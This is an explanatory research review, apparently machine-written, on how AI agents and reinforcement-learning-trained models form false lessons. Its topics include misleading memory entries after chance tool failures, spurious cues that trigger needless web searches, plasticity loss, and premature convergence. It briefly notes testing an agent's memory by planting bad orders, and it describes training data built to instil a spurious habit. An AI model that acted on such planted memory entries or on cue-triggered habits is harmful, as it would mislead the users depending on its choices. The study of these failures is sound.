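In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with that statement and 18.1 points without it. Switching is easier to defend without the statement, because a recent failure might mean the tool is still broken. The 4.2-point effect is more clearly an error, since the statement ruled out that reason.

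One case from the half with the statement shows how the mistake can happen. After a backup tool failed by chance, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that advised trying the other tool immediately in the same run. This was sensible advice for recovering from an error, but the reader applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked the worse tool, citing "the stored guidance". When given an irrelevant fact instead, the same model reasoned that the earlier failure had no bearing on the new run and picked the better tool.

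### Why lucky successes did less harm

Skinner described rewards that strengthen a useless action. The corresponding case in Nakayashiki's experiment is a lucky success of the worse tool, where the effect was only 0.2 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to this kind of superstition. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds after reading a lesson from that tool's lucky success, and in none after reading an irrelevant fact.

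The difference between failures and successes may come from ReasoningBank's instructions, since only the failure instruction is to identify something to fix. After a lucky success, the log also contains a strong reason not to use the worse tool again. But the scripted agent also cited reliability when it chose the better tool and gave no reason when it chose the worse one. The experiment can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

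An agent that keeps no log of past results might do worse after a lucky success, because it couldn't check the lesson it drew from that success against earlier results. Nakayashiki didn't test this.

### Differences between models and two changed instructions

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, regardless of which result they had seen or whether they had read the matched lesson or the irrelevant fact. The effect was small for GPT-6 Luna (3.1 percentage points) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points), and ranged from 10.5 to 35.2 points for the other six models.

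Naming the worse tool in a lesson did not explain these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of the lessons it wrote after a chance failure, yet the lessons did not harm their readers. In one lesson, it wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool, but in one lesson it called a tool's historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", and the reader of that lesson switched tools.

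Some models that resisted bad instructions still acted on bad lessons. Kimi K3 never followed the bare order to use the worse tool in 1,024 attempts, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. Both still chose the worse tool in more than 10% of cases after reading a lesson from a chance failure. A developer who tests an agent's memory only by planting bad orders would miss this problem.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added an instruction to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and included a direction to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the six models with the largest effects chose the worse tool after a chance failure, and the average for all eleven models.

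| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The single instruction worked better on average, but the note worked better for Grok 4.7, and neither had much effect on Mistral Large 4. The single instruction used neutral wording and explicitly offered the option to change nothing, so the result doesn't show which of these made the difference.

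Either change could also make an agent slower to notice a real fault. Every failure in this experiment was temporary, so ignoring it was the right response. But in Ye's test with changing tools, a failure could mean that a group of tools had stopped working, and an agent that dismissed it as bad luck would have kept calling them. A good instruction has to work for both kinds of failure, and Nakayashiki tested only temporary ones.

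Each reader in the experiment saw one lesson, once, and named a tool without running it. The experiment therefore doesn't show lock-in, which depends on what happens to a false rule after an agent has stored and reused it. Because the worlds were invented, it also doesn't show how often real agents face such choices. On the other hand, readers could check the lesson against a complete and reliable log, which many working agents lack.

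### How irrelevant cues become tied to tools

Reinforcement learning can put a false rule directly into a model's weights. Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes everything the model wrote in above-average attempts more likely and everything in below-average attempts less likely. Zhang points out that every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit. An agent's run can last 100 turns or more, and if it fails because of one wrong tool call on turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

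TD(λ) gives the most credit to the latest action, while GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and a useless step happens to appear in three of the successes and one of the failures. Training then makes that step more likely. Accidents like this tend to cancel out over many tasks, but a misleading pattern that runs through the whole training set does not.

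In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, which usually required a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually required running Python code. In one version, every factual question began with a source label that looked like a web index number. The label had no bearing on whether a search was necessary, but the model could earn the same reward by learning to search either when a question asked for facts or when it saw the label.

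The researchers then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the label. On a set of school-level problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. A tag reading "REFERENCE" and an instruction about how to format the answer also led to needless searches. Before training, the model almost never searched on maths problems, with or without these cues.

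The extra searches often did little harm to accuracy. On the school-level problems, the model got 83.0% right with the label and 84.4% without it. An evaluation that checked only final answers would barely have detected the habit, and a reward based only on final answers does little to remove it during training. The formatting instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The cue had to be highly predictive during training. When all the training questions with the formatting instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on the harder maths problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was still 11.7 points when 80% of those questions were factual, but it vanished at 70%, so a moderate number of counterexamples was enough to prevent the habit. An agent whose early tasks are all of one type might not see enough counterexamples. However, Yang and colleagues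 didn't vary the order of the training data or test whether more balanced training would undo the habit later.

### Why only one tool was affected

Attaching cues that suggested programming, such as a code notebook header, to the maths problems had no comparable effect. On factual questions from the same source as the training set, the notebook header lowered the rate of needless Python calls by 0.3 percentage points, and a "CODE" tag raised it by 0.7 points.

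Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. As the model got better at searching, training strengthened its tendency to search, and the cue could become one of the triggers for searching. Its use of Python showed no similar improvement that a cue could become attached to.

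When they swapped the cues, search-related cues on maths problems still produced no clear increase in needless Python calls, which fits this explanation. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though the model had learned to search well. So the meaning of the cue seems to matter too, since the model linked web search to a web index label far more readily than to a notebook header.

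The evidence for the role of skill is limited, however. Search was the only tool the model learned to use well, so something else about search could explain the result. Yang and colleagues also used a single 7-billion-parameter model and trained it only once in each condition, for 30 steps. A stronger test would be to train the model until it used Python just as well, then check whether programming cues began to trigger needless code.

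### Rewarding the decision to use a tool

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call during training. The judge saw the question, the tool and the input, and decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × the number of unnecessary calls

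A correct answer now earned 0.5 instead of 1 after one needless search, and nothing after two. The penalty made it less rewarding to search because of the label than because the question required it.

With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without a cue. Its accuracy on the school-level problems with the web index label was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% after training without the penalty.

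With this approach, the model also learns from the judge's mistakes. If the judge regularly dismissed useful searches as unnecessary, the model would learn to avoid them. Yang and colleagues reported the effect of the penalty only on maths problems, where a search is almost never useful, so their results don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

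## How early training data can damage later learning in a neural network

Yang and colleagues' model never learned to search needlessly when enough of its training data contradicted the misleading cue. But contradicting data can help only if the network can still learn from it. Some networks lose part of that ability early in training, so an agent that uses one can collect all the evidence it needs and still behave badly.

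### Training on a store of past experience

Most of the evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, usually in video games or simulated robots. Many agents trained this way store their past steps in a replay buffer. Each entry records what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it received and what it observed next. After each step, the agent adds an entry, draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts its weights to fit that batch.

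The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per environment step. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), gives a ratio of 0.25 for the original DQN, an early Atari-playing agent, and 1 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots. A higher ratio gets more learning out of each step, which helps when steps are slow or expensive.

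If the buffer keeps everything and the agent draws from it uniformly, old entries come up more often because they have been there longer. By step T, the number of times the agent has drawn an entry from step i is roughly proportional to ln(T/i). After a million steps, an entry from step 1,000 has come up about ten times as often as one from step 500,000, since ln 1,000 is 6.9 and ln 2 is 0.69. The entries drawn most often therefore come from a policy that had barely begun to learn.

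### The primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. A network overfits when it matches a small set of data so closely that it does badly on other data.

In one experiment, two agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The first made the usual one update per step. The second collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on those alone. It then resumed normal training but still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

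Another experiment in the paper was closer to normal practice. The agent made nine updates per step from the start and again performed poorly. The researchers then gave its buffer to a new network with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

Unlike the greedy agent with two tools, this agent had collected enough evidence for a network without its history to learn from. In a pole swing-up task, another failing agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but made no progress.

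The remedy was to give the network's last few layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The number of layers reset depended on the algorithm. For SPR, which plays Atari games, the researchers reset only the last of five layers. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven. For SAC, whose networks have only about three layers, they reset all of them.

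The table shows average scores, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. An Atari score of 1 equals a human player's score, and the maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

| Algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR (Atari games) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC (robots, from body sensors) | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ (robots, from images) | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more at higher replay ratios. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. They made little difference on tasks that the agent already learned well, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

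Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent performs badly just after a reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps. The agent could relearn without collecting the data again because the buffer still held all its past experience. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly. Even a short collapse could be unacceptable in an agent doing real work, and *AltNet* (2025) lists these sharp drops as a drawback of full resets.

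### Had the network learned its first data too well?

The success of resets doesn't show what was wrong with the old weights, because replacing weights removes almost any defect. For the same reason, the success of the new network that learned from the failing agent's buffer doesn't identify the defect either.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the heavy early training on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their agents collected 1,000 entries and then made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates on them. The researchers looked at the agent's critic, the part of SAC that estimates Q, the total future reward from taking an action. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

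target = r + γ × Q(next situation, next action)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The next action comes from the agent's current policy, and the buffer may hold no example of it. If the critic overestimates such an action, the target is too high, and the next update passes the error on to the estimate for the earlier action. Without new data, nothing corrects the error, and it can keep growing.

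Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so no correct estimate can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. During the heavy training, the estimates started at a reasonable level and then rose drastically, even for situations and actions in the buffer. An overfitted critic should have been accurate on that data, so Hussing and colleagues argued that the network had failed to fit its early data.

To test this, they rescaled the outputs of the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length, which takes one line of code and makes runaway estimates much less likely. After 100,000 updates on the first 1,000 entries, an agent with this change began to learn immediately. Many agents without it also recovered, but only after a long time and many more samples. These results are less bleak than the 2022 result, but the task was also easier.

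The problem also occurred later in training. With 32 updates per step, the critic's estimates for a simulated humanoid learning to run diverged at different times in different training runs.

Diverging estimates explain only part of the damage, because at 32 updates per step, resets still improved agents that already had the rescaling. But a reset can help only if the buffer already contains useful data. On a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, resets alone left SAC no better than a random policy, while rescaling alone produced good results.

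### Measuring a network's ability to learn

The broader rival explanation is loss of plasticity, meaning that the network has become worse at learning from new data in general. Klein and colleagues define it as the old network's final error minus that of a newly initialised network, after both are trained on the same new task. A positive difference means the old network has lost plasticity.

According to their survey, recent research has moved away from early overfitting and towards changes inside the network that researchers can measure. Three measures are especially common:

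- **Dormant neurons.** A neuron's score is its average activity, ignoring sign, divided by the average for its layer. If a neuron averages 0.002 in a layer that averages 0.5, its score is 0.004. Below a small threshold such as 0.01, the neuron counts as dormant because it contributes very little to the output.
- **Weight norm.** This is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes the network's behaviour less.
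- **Feature rank.** This counts how many independent directions the last hidden layer really uses. A network with a low rank gives different situations nearly the same internal description, which makes it harder to learn different values for them.

The effect of the weight norm is clearest in networks whose output stays the same if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. With the widely used Adam optimiser, the effective learning rate in such a network is

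effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖

where η is the learning rate the developer has set and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, as Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. If the norm doubles, the effective rate halves. Later data then moves the network less, much as it moved the average less when the step size shrank too quickly.

Feature rank depends on the singular values of the layer's outputs, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. If the singular values are 10, 5, 4 and 1, the first three are needed to reach 90%, so the effective rank is 3. If they are 18, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first alone reaches 90%, so the effective rank is 1.

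A network that has lost plasticity often shows several of these changes at once, so it is hard to tell causes from symptoms. Some of Hussing and colleagues' agents also got stuck with a low feature rank after their value estimates exploded and then collapsed. *AltNet* describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as still unknown.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

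| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to early data | The network fits its early data well and later data poorly, and different early data would change the outcome |
| General loss of plasticity | The network struggles with any new target, even an arbitrary one |
| Diverging value estimates | Estimates are far too high even on data the network has trained on, and stabilising them restores learning |

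One way to test for a loss of plasticity is plasticity injection, which Klein and colleagues describe as both a remedy and a diagnostic tool. The researcher freezes the old final layers and adds two identical copies of a new random network, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign:

new estimate = old estimate + copy 1 − copy 2

The copies cancel out at first, so the agent's estimates and buffer are the same as before. From then on, only copy 1 learns. If the agent now improves substantially, the old layers' inability to learn was holding it back.

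Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly throughout training. They added random offsets to the critic's outputs and measured how much of the resulting error the critic could remove in a fixed number of updates. They also tracked its highest value estimates to check separately for divergence.

In one experiment, SAC agents controlled three simulated robots for a million steps, with random noise in the observations or actions. Noise that averages zero should cancel out over a long run unless early samples count for more than later ones. Resets improved the final results on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise on all three.

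On those harder tasks, plasticity fell most in the early stages of training, and observation noise made the drop larger. Plasticity also fell after each reset, but by less each time. Each reset network started with a larger and more varied buffer than the one before, which fits the idea that heavy training on a small early sample reduces plasticity. The researchers did not vary the buffer separately to test this.

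The worst failure happened because the four-legged robot's value estimates diverged under the noisiest observations, and training never recovered. The humanoid's estimates did not diverge under the same noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp concluded that keeping the estimates stable matters more for SAC than preventing overfitting to noisy early samples. On the easiest task, noise even left the networks more plastic on average.

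Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) still treats overfitting to early experience as a central problem at high replay ratios. All three explanations can be right about different agents, and a developer can't tell from a falling score alone which one applies.

### Earlier findings outside reinforcement learning

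Early training can harm a network's later learning even without rewards or a replay buffer. In 2020, Ash and Adams studied warm-starting, in which a network trained on part of a dataset continues training once more data arrives. Such a network can perform worse on new examples than one trained on all the data from random weights.

A network damaged by early data may still reach as low a training error as an undamaged one. Lyle and colleagues therefore separate loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to reduce its training error, from primacy bias, where early data makes it perform worse on new examples. A test that measures only training error would miss the second problem.

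Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink and perturb, is a partial reset:

new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × random weights

With α near 1, the network keeps most of what it has learned but may not recover its plasticity, and with α near 0 it loses most of its knowledge. One later Atari agent used an α of about 0.8 for its early layers and fully reset the final ones.

Achille and colleagues described critical learning periods in neural networks in the late 2010s, borrowing the term from biology. These are early phases of training in which data has an unusually strong influence on the final network.

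### Early data in the pretraining of language models

A language model is pretrained on a huge collection of text before it becomes an agent, and the data it sees early in pretraining could matter too. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, began with small image classifiers. Some first trained on random labels for 30,000 updates, while others trained on the real labels. Both groups then trained for 120,000 updates, mostly on the real labels.

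Starting with random labels left narrow networks less accurate at the end of training, even though they had forgotten most of those labels by then. In sufficiently wide networks, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, a model saw either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three quarters of the updates used English and the rest used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that had started with an alternative were worse at predicting English at the end of training.

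This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two groups also saw different amounts of English. English made up 87.5% of all updates for the models that started with it and only 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half of training was long enough for the models to mostly converge, which would reduce the problem. A cleaner test would still give both groups the same data in a different order.

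The remedy, which replaced 30% of all updates with a sample of the English data, has the same problem. With this change, the 1-billion-parameter models did better on English and on all the data combined. But they also trained on more English than before, so the gain may not have come from training on it early.

Long training can also reduce plasticity in language models, whatever data came first. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

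At first, training on other languages often helped the models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also declined eventually, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause.

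The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both model sizes are far outside the range the researchers tested. The estimates agree with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but found no consistent decline in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion.

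Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the usual measures tracked the decline reliably enough for a developer to use it as a warning. The 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity after the fifth cycle with no further rise in dormant neurons. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles while the model's ability to learn Vietnamese got worse.

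### Further training of a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning of language models often differs from the robot experiments. GRPO, for example, normally trains on new attempts from the current model and then discards them, so old attempts don't accumulate in a buffer. It also has no critic whose estimates could diverge, because it compares each attempt with the average of its group.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves a model close to where it started. They approximated each trained model by assuming that its outputs had changed in proportion to the change in its weights. They measured how far the approximation's predictions were from the real model's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was at most 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but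 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on written examples. The internal features of the models trained by reinforcement learning had also changed much less.

They call this a primacy bias because what a model learns in pretraining limits what it learns afterwards. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems of different difficulty and gave it 128 attempts at each problem in an olympiad test. Before this training, it solved 68.8% of the problems at least once. The figure was 66.4% after training on easy problems and 69.9% after training on hard ones.

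When the researchers trained the model on the hard problems for four times as long, it solved more of the problems that the original model could not, but it forgot how to solve some easier ones. A model can therefore move beyond its pretraining, though it may lose some earlier abilities. But the study looked at the influence of pretraining as a whole, and did not test whether the first tasks in reinforcement learning affect how well a model learns later ones.

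*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) repeated the heavy early training of the 2022 experiment with a language model, training it excessively on a single initial batch. The overfitted model then generated poorer data for its own further training, as the robot agents had. The test was deliberately extreme, so it shows that this damage is possible, but not that ordinary training causes it.

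None of these studies shows that a large language model's first ordinary reinforcement learning tasks make it permanently worse at learning from later ones. The clearest cases of this damage come from small networks trained repeatedly on a small buffer of data. Reinforcement learning can still make a language model's actions less varied, but this is different from losing the ability to learn.

Resets don't carry over easily either. Klein and colleagues warn that a full reset without a buffer can erase what a network knew, and an agent's logs contain only a tiny part of what its model learned in pretraining. A developer who suspects that early training has damaged the invoice assistant could instead go back to the original pretrained model and train it on all the logs in mixed order. Like the robot agent's new network, the model would start without the damage and still learn from all the past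 experience. Any bias in the logs would remain, including the missing trials of tool B.

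## How reinforcement learning can settle on one behaviour too soon

A network can keep all its plasticity and still get stuck if its training data no longer contains the behaviour it should learn. This can happen in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data. Once it favours one behaviour, it produces fewer examples of the others. Premature convergence means settling on one behaviour before trying the alternatives enough to compare them.

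### Why a rare action gains ground slowly

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A always earns a reward of 0.5 and action B always earns 1.0. The policy holds one number for each action, its logit θ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / sum of exp(θ(b)) over all actions b

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward, r̄. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives π(a)(r(a) − r̄), so with step size η,

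expected change in θ(a) = η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

If the agent picks A and B equally often, the average reward r̄ is 0.75 and the push on B, leaving out η, is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If B's probability has fallen to 2%, r̄ is 0.51 and the push is 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098, about 13 times weaker. The push is weaker because the agent hardly ever picks B, even though B's advantage over the average has almost doubled.

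With a step size of 0.1, B needs about 570 updates to rise from 2% to 50%, and about 10,100 to get there from 0.1%. An early accident that makes B rare can therefore delay its recovery by thousands of updates, but does not prevent it.

These figures assume that every update equals its expected value, but a real agent learns only from the actions it samples. If B has a probability of 2%, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no B. Every attempt in such a group earns 0.5, so none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. When a group does contain one B and seven As, GRPO reinforces B strongly, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group.

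### Committal behaviour

Sampling can also push a policy in the wrong direction. After each action, the basic method makes that action more likely in proportion to its reward r minus a number b, called the baseline. If b is 0, picking A makes A more likely, because its reward of 0.5 is positive. The update is larger when the agent picks B, so the updates favour B on average, but a few early picks of A can make further picks of A more likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has just done.

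In one experiment, the better of two actions gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. The baseline was −1, so even the worse action counted as a gain. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% settled on the worse action at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

These runs used the natural policy gradient, which divides each sampled update by the action's probability. This removes the factor π(a) that made B's recovery so slow. With exact expected updates, the method approaches the best policy exponentially fast. With sampled actions, however, it has some chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. The basic softmax method does eventually find the best action.

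Whether a policy can get stuck on one action depends on how quickly its chance of trying others shrinks when it happens to keep picking that action. Suppose the chance of trying something different at step t is 1/t. The probability of never doing so between step 2 and step N is then 1/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the probability of never trying anything different stays above one half. The two cases differ for the same reason as the step sizes 1/n and 1/n² in the averaging rule. The basic softmax method shrinks the chance at about the 1/t rate, while the natural gradient shrinks it exponentially.

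Mei and colleagues also proved that there is a trade-off between speed and reliability. In a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that converges faster than 1/t carries some risk of failure. One way to reduce this risk is to train several copies independently and keep the best. If each copy fails 22% of the time, four copies will all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

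The proofs assume noise-free rewards, and the main results concern a single repeated decision. A language model's policy is far more complicated, because changing its weights for one question also changes its answers to others. GRPO also has some protection because it uses an estimate of the policy's current average reward as a baseline, which it subtracts from each reward. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), the natural gradient reaches the best policy if the baseline is the actual average.

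Chung and colleagues proved that another remedy works even with noisy rewards. The agent keeps picking every action with at least a minimum probability, and the update corrects for the extra picks. The minimum may shrink over time if it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers usually track how far a policy has narrowed by measuring its entropy:

H = −sum of π(a) × ln π(a) over all actions a

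The entropy H is 0.69 when two actions are equally likely. It drops to 0.10 when their probabilities are 98% and 2%, and to 0 when the agent always picks the same one. For a language model, researchers average H over the tokens in its output.

During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, the entropy of the model's outputs often falls rapidly. *STARE* (2026) describes how the attempts within a group become nearly alike, which limits how long training remains useful because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, delays the fall in entropy but doesn't prevent it.

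Cui and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), linked the fall in entropy to the covariance between an action's probability and the size of its update. In other words, entropy falls when training mostly reinforces what the model was already likely to do. *UloRL* (2025) tested a similar idea by excluding from training the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence. In all three models tested, entropy fell under ordinary training but rose with this change.

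Low entropy can be harmless. A model's outputs also become less varied when it stops making arithmetic mistakes, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy doesn't show whether the model has lost these mistakes or a correct method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, and that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. To find out whether a model has lost something useful, researchers have to check which problems it can still solve.

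### New abilities or sharper old ones?

The usual check for whether a model has settled on one behaviour too soon is pass@k, the probability that it solves a problem at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their original versions at k = 1 but did worse at k = 256. Many researchers concluded that this training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find and less likely to find unusual ones.

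The evidence for this crossover was weaker than it looked. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public models. Only one met a statistical standard for a crossover, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

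Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the trained models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Hard problems became easier on average, but 2–3% of the problems that the original models had solved were never solved after training, and these accounted for the whole loss at high k. On these problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the original model's most common mistake. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang gave the models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue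 from.

This resembles lock-in, since the model could produce a correct answer before training but not afterwards. But tests of finished models can't show whether more training would restore that ability, or whether the order of the training data mattered. If a second run with the data in a different order lost the ability to solve the same problems, the cause would be the original model's tendencies rather than an accident of early training.

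Training made wrong answers more common even though they earn no reward, probably because the narrowing spreads from other problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found such an effect on training questions that a model had never solved. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing directly from these questions, because every attempt earns zero. Yet it gave fewer distinct answers to them than the original model did in the same number of attempts. Over a long run, it also solved fewer training questions in total than the original model did by sampling alone.

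Other results suggest that training can add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This doesn't prove that the ability was entirely new, because a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. But training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the original model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it.

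Sharpening doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve, either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school-level maths. Its first-try success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Training can evidently help a model with many problems while leaving it unable to solve a few others, and an average over all of them may hide the loss.

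### Does training make agents explore more or less?

Two 2025 studies of language models in bandit tasks seem to reach opposite conclusions. The first, *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5 models on games with five options and 50 rounds, then tested them over 300 rounds. Some models learned from the rewards in the game. Others earned a reward for making the same choice as the UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus to options that have been tried only a few times.

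The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including suffix failures, where the agent never returned to the best option.

| | Rounds on the best option | Suffix failures from round 50 | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on game rewards | 79.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
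| Greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Training made the model better on average but also made it abandon the best option in some runs, which it had never done before. However, the counts are small, since 4.7% of the 64 runs is three and 9.4% is six. The model trained on game rewards did no worse on this measure than UCB, which Chen and colleagues had set to explore less than the standard version.

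The model trained to match UCB gave a clue about what had gone wrong. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula close to this one:

score = Q + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

Q and n are the option's average reward and number of uses, as in UCB, and C is a constant. But UCB has the total number of rounds inside the logarithm, so a neglected option's bonus keeps growing, while in the model's version it stays the same. With C = 0.5, a tool that fails on its first use keeps a score of 0.42 for as long as the agent ignores it. A tool that works 60% of the time will almost always score higher, so the agent may never return to the first one. The model didn't follow its formula exactly, but when it deviated, it mostly did so by favouring the option with the best average so far.

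Near the end of a game, UCB mostly picks the option with the best average reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could therefore earn most of its reward by doing the same, without learning when to explore.

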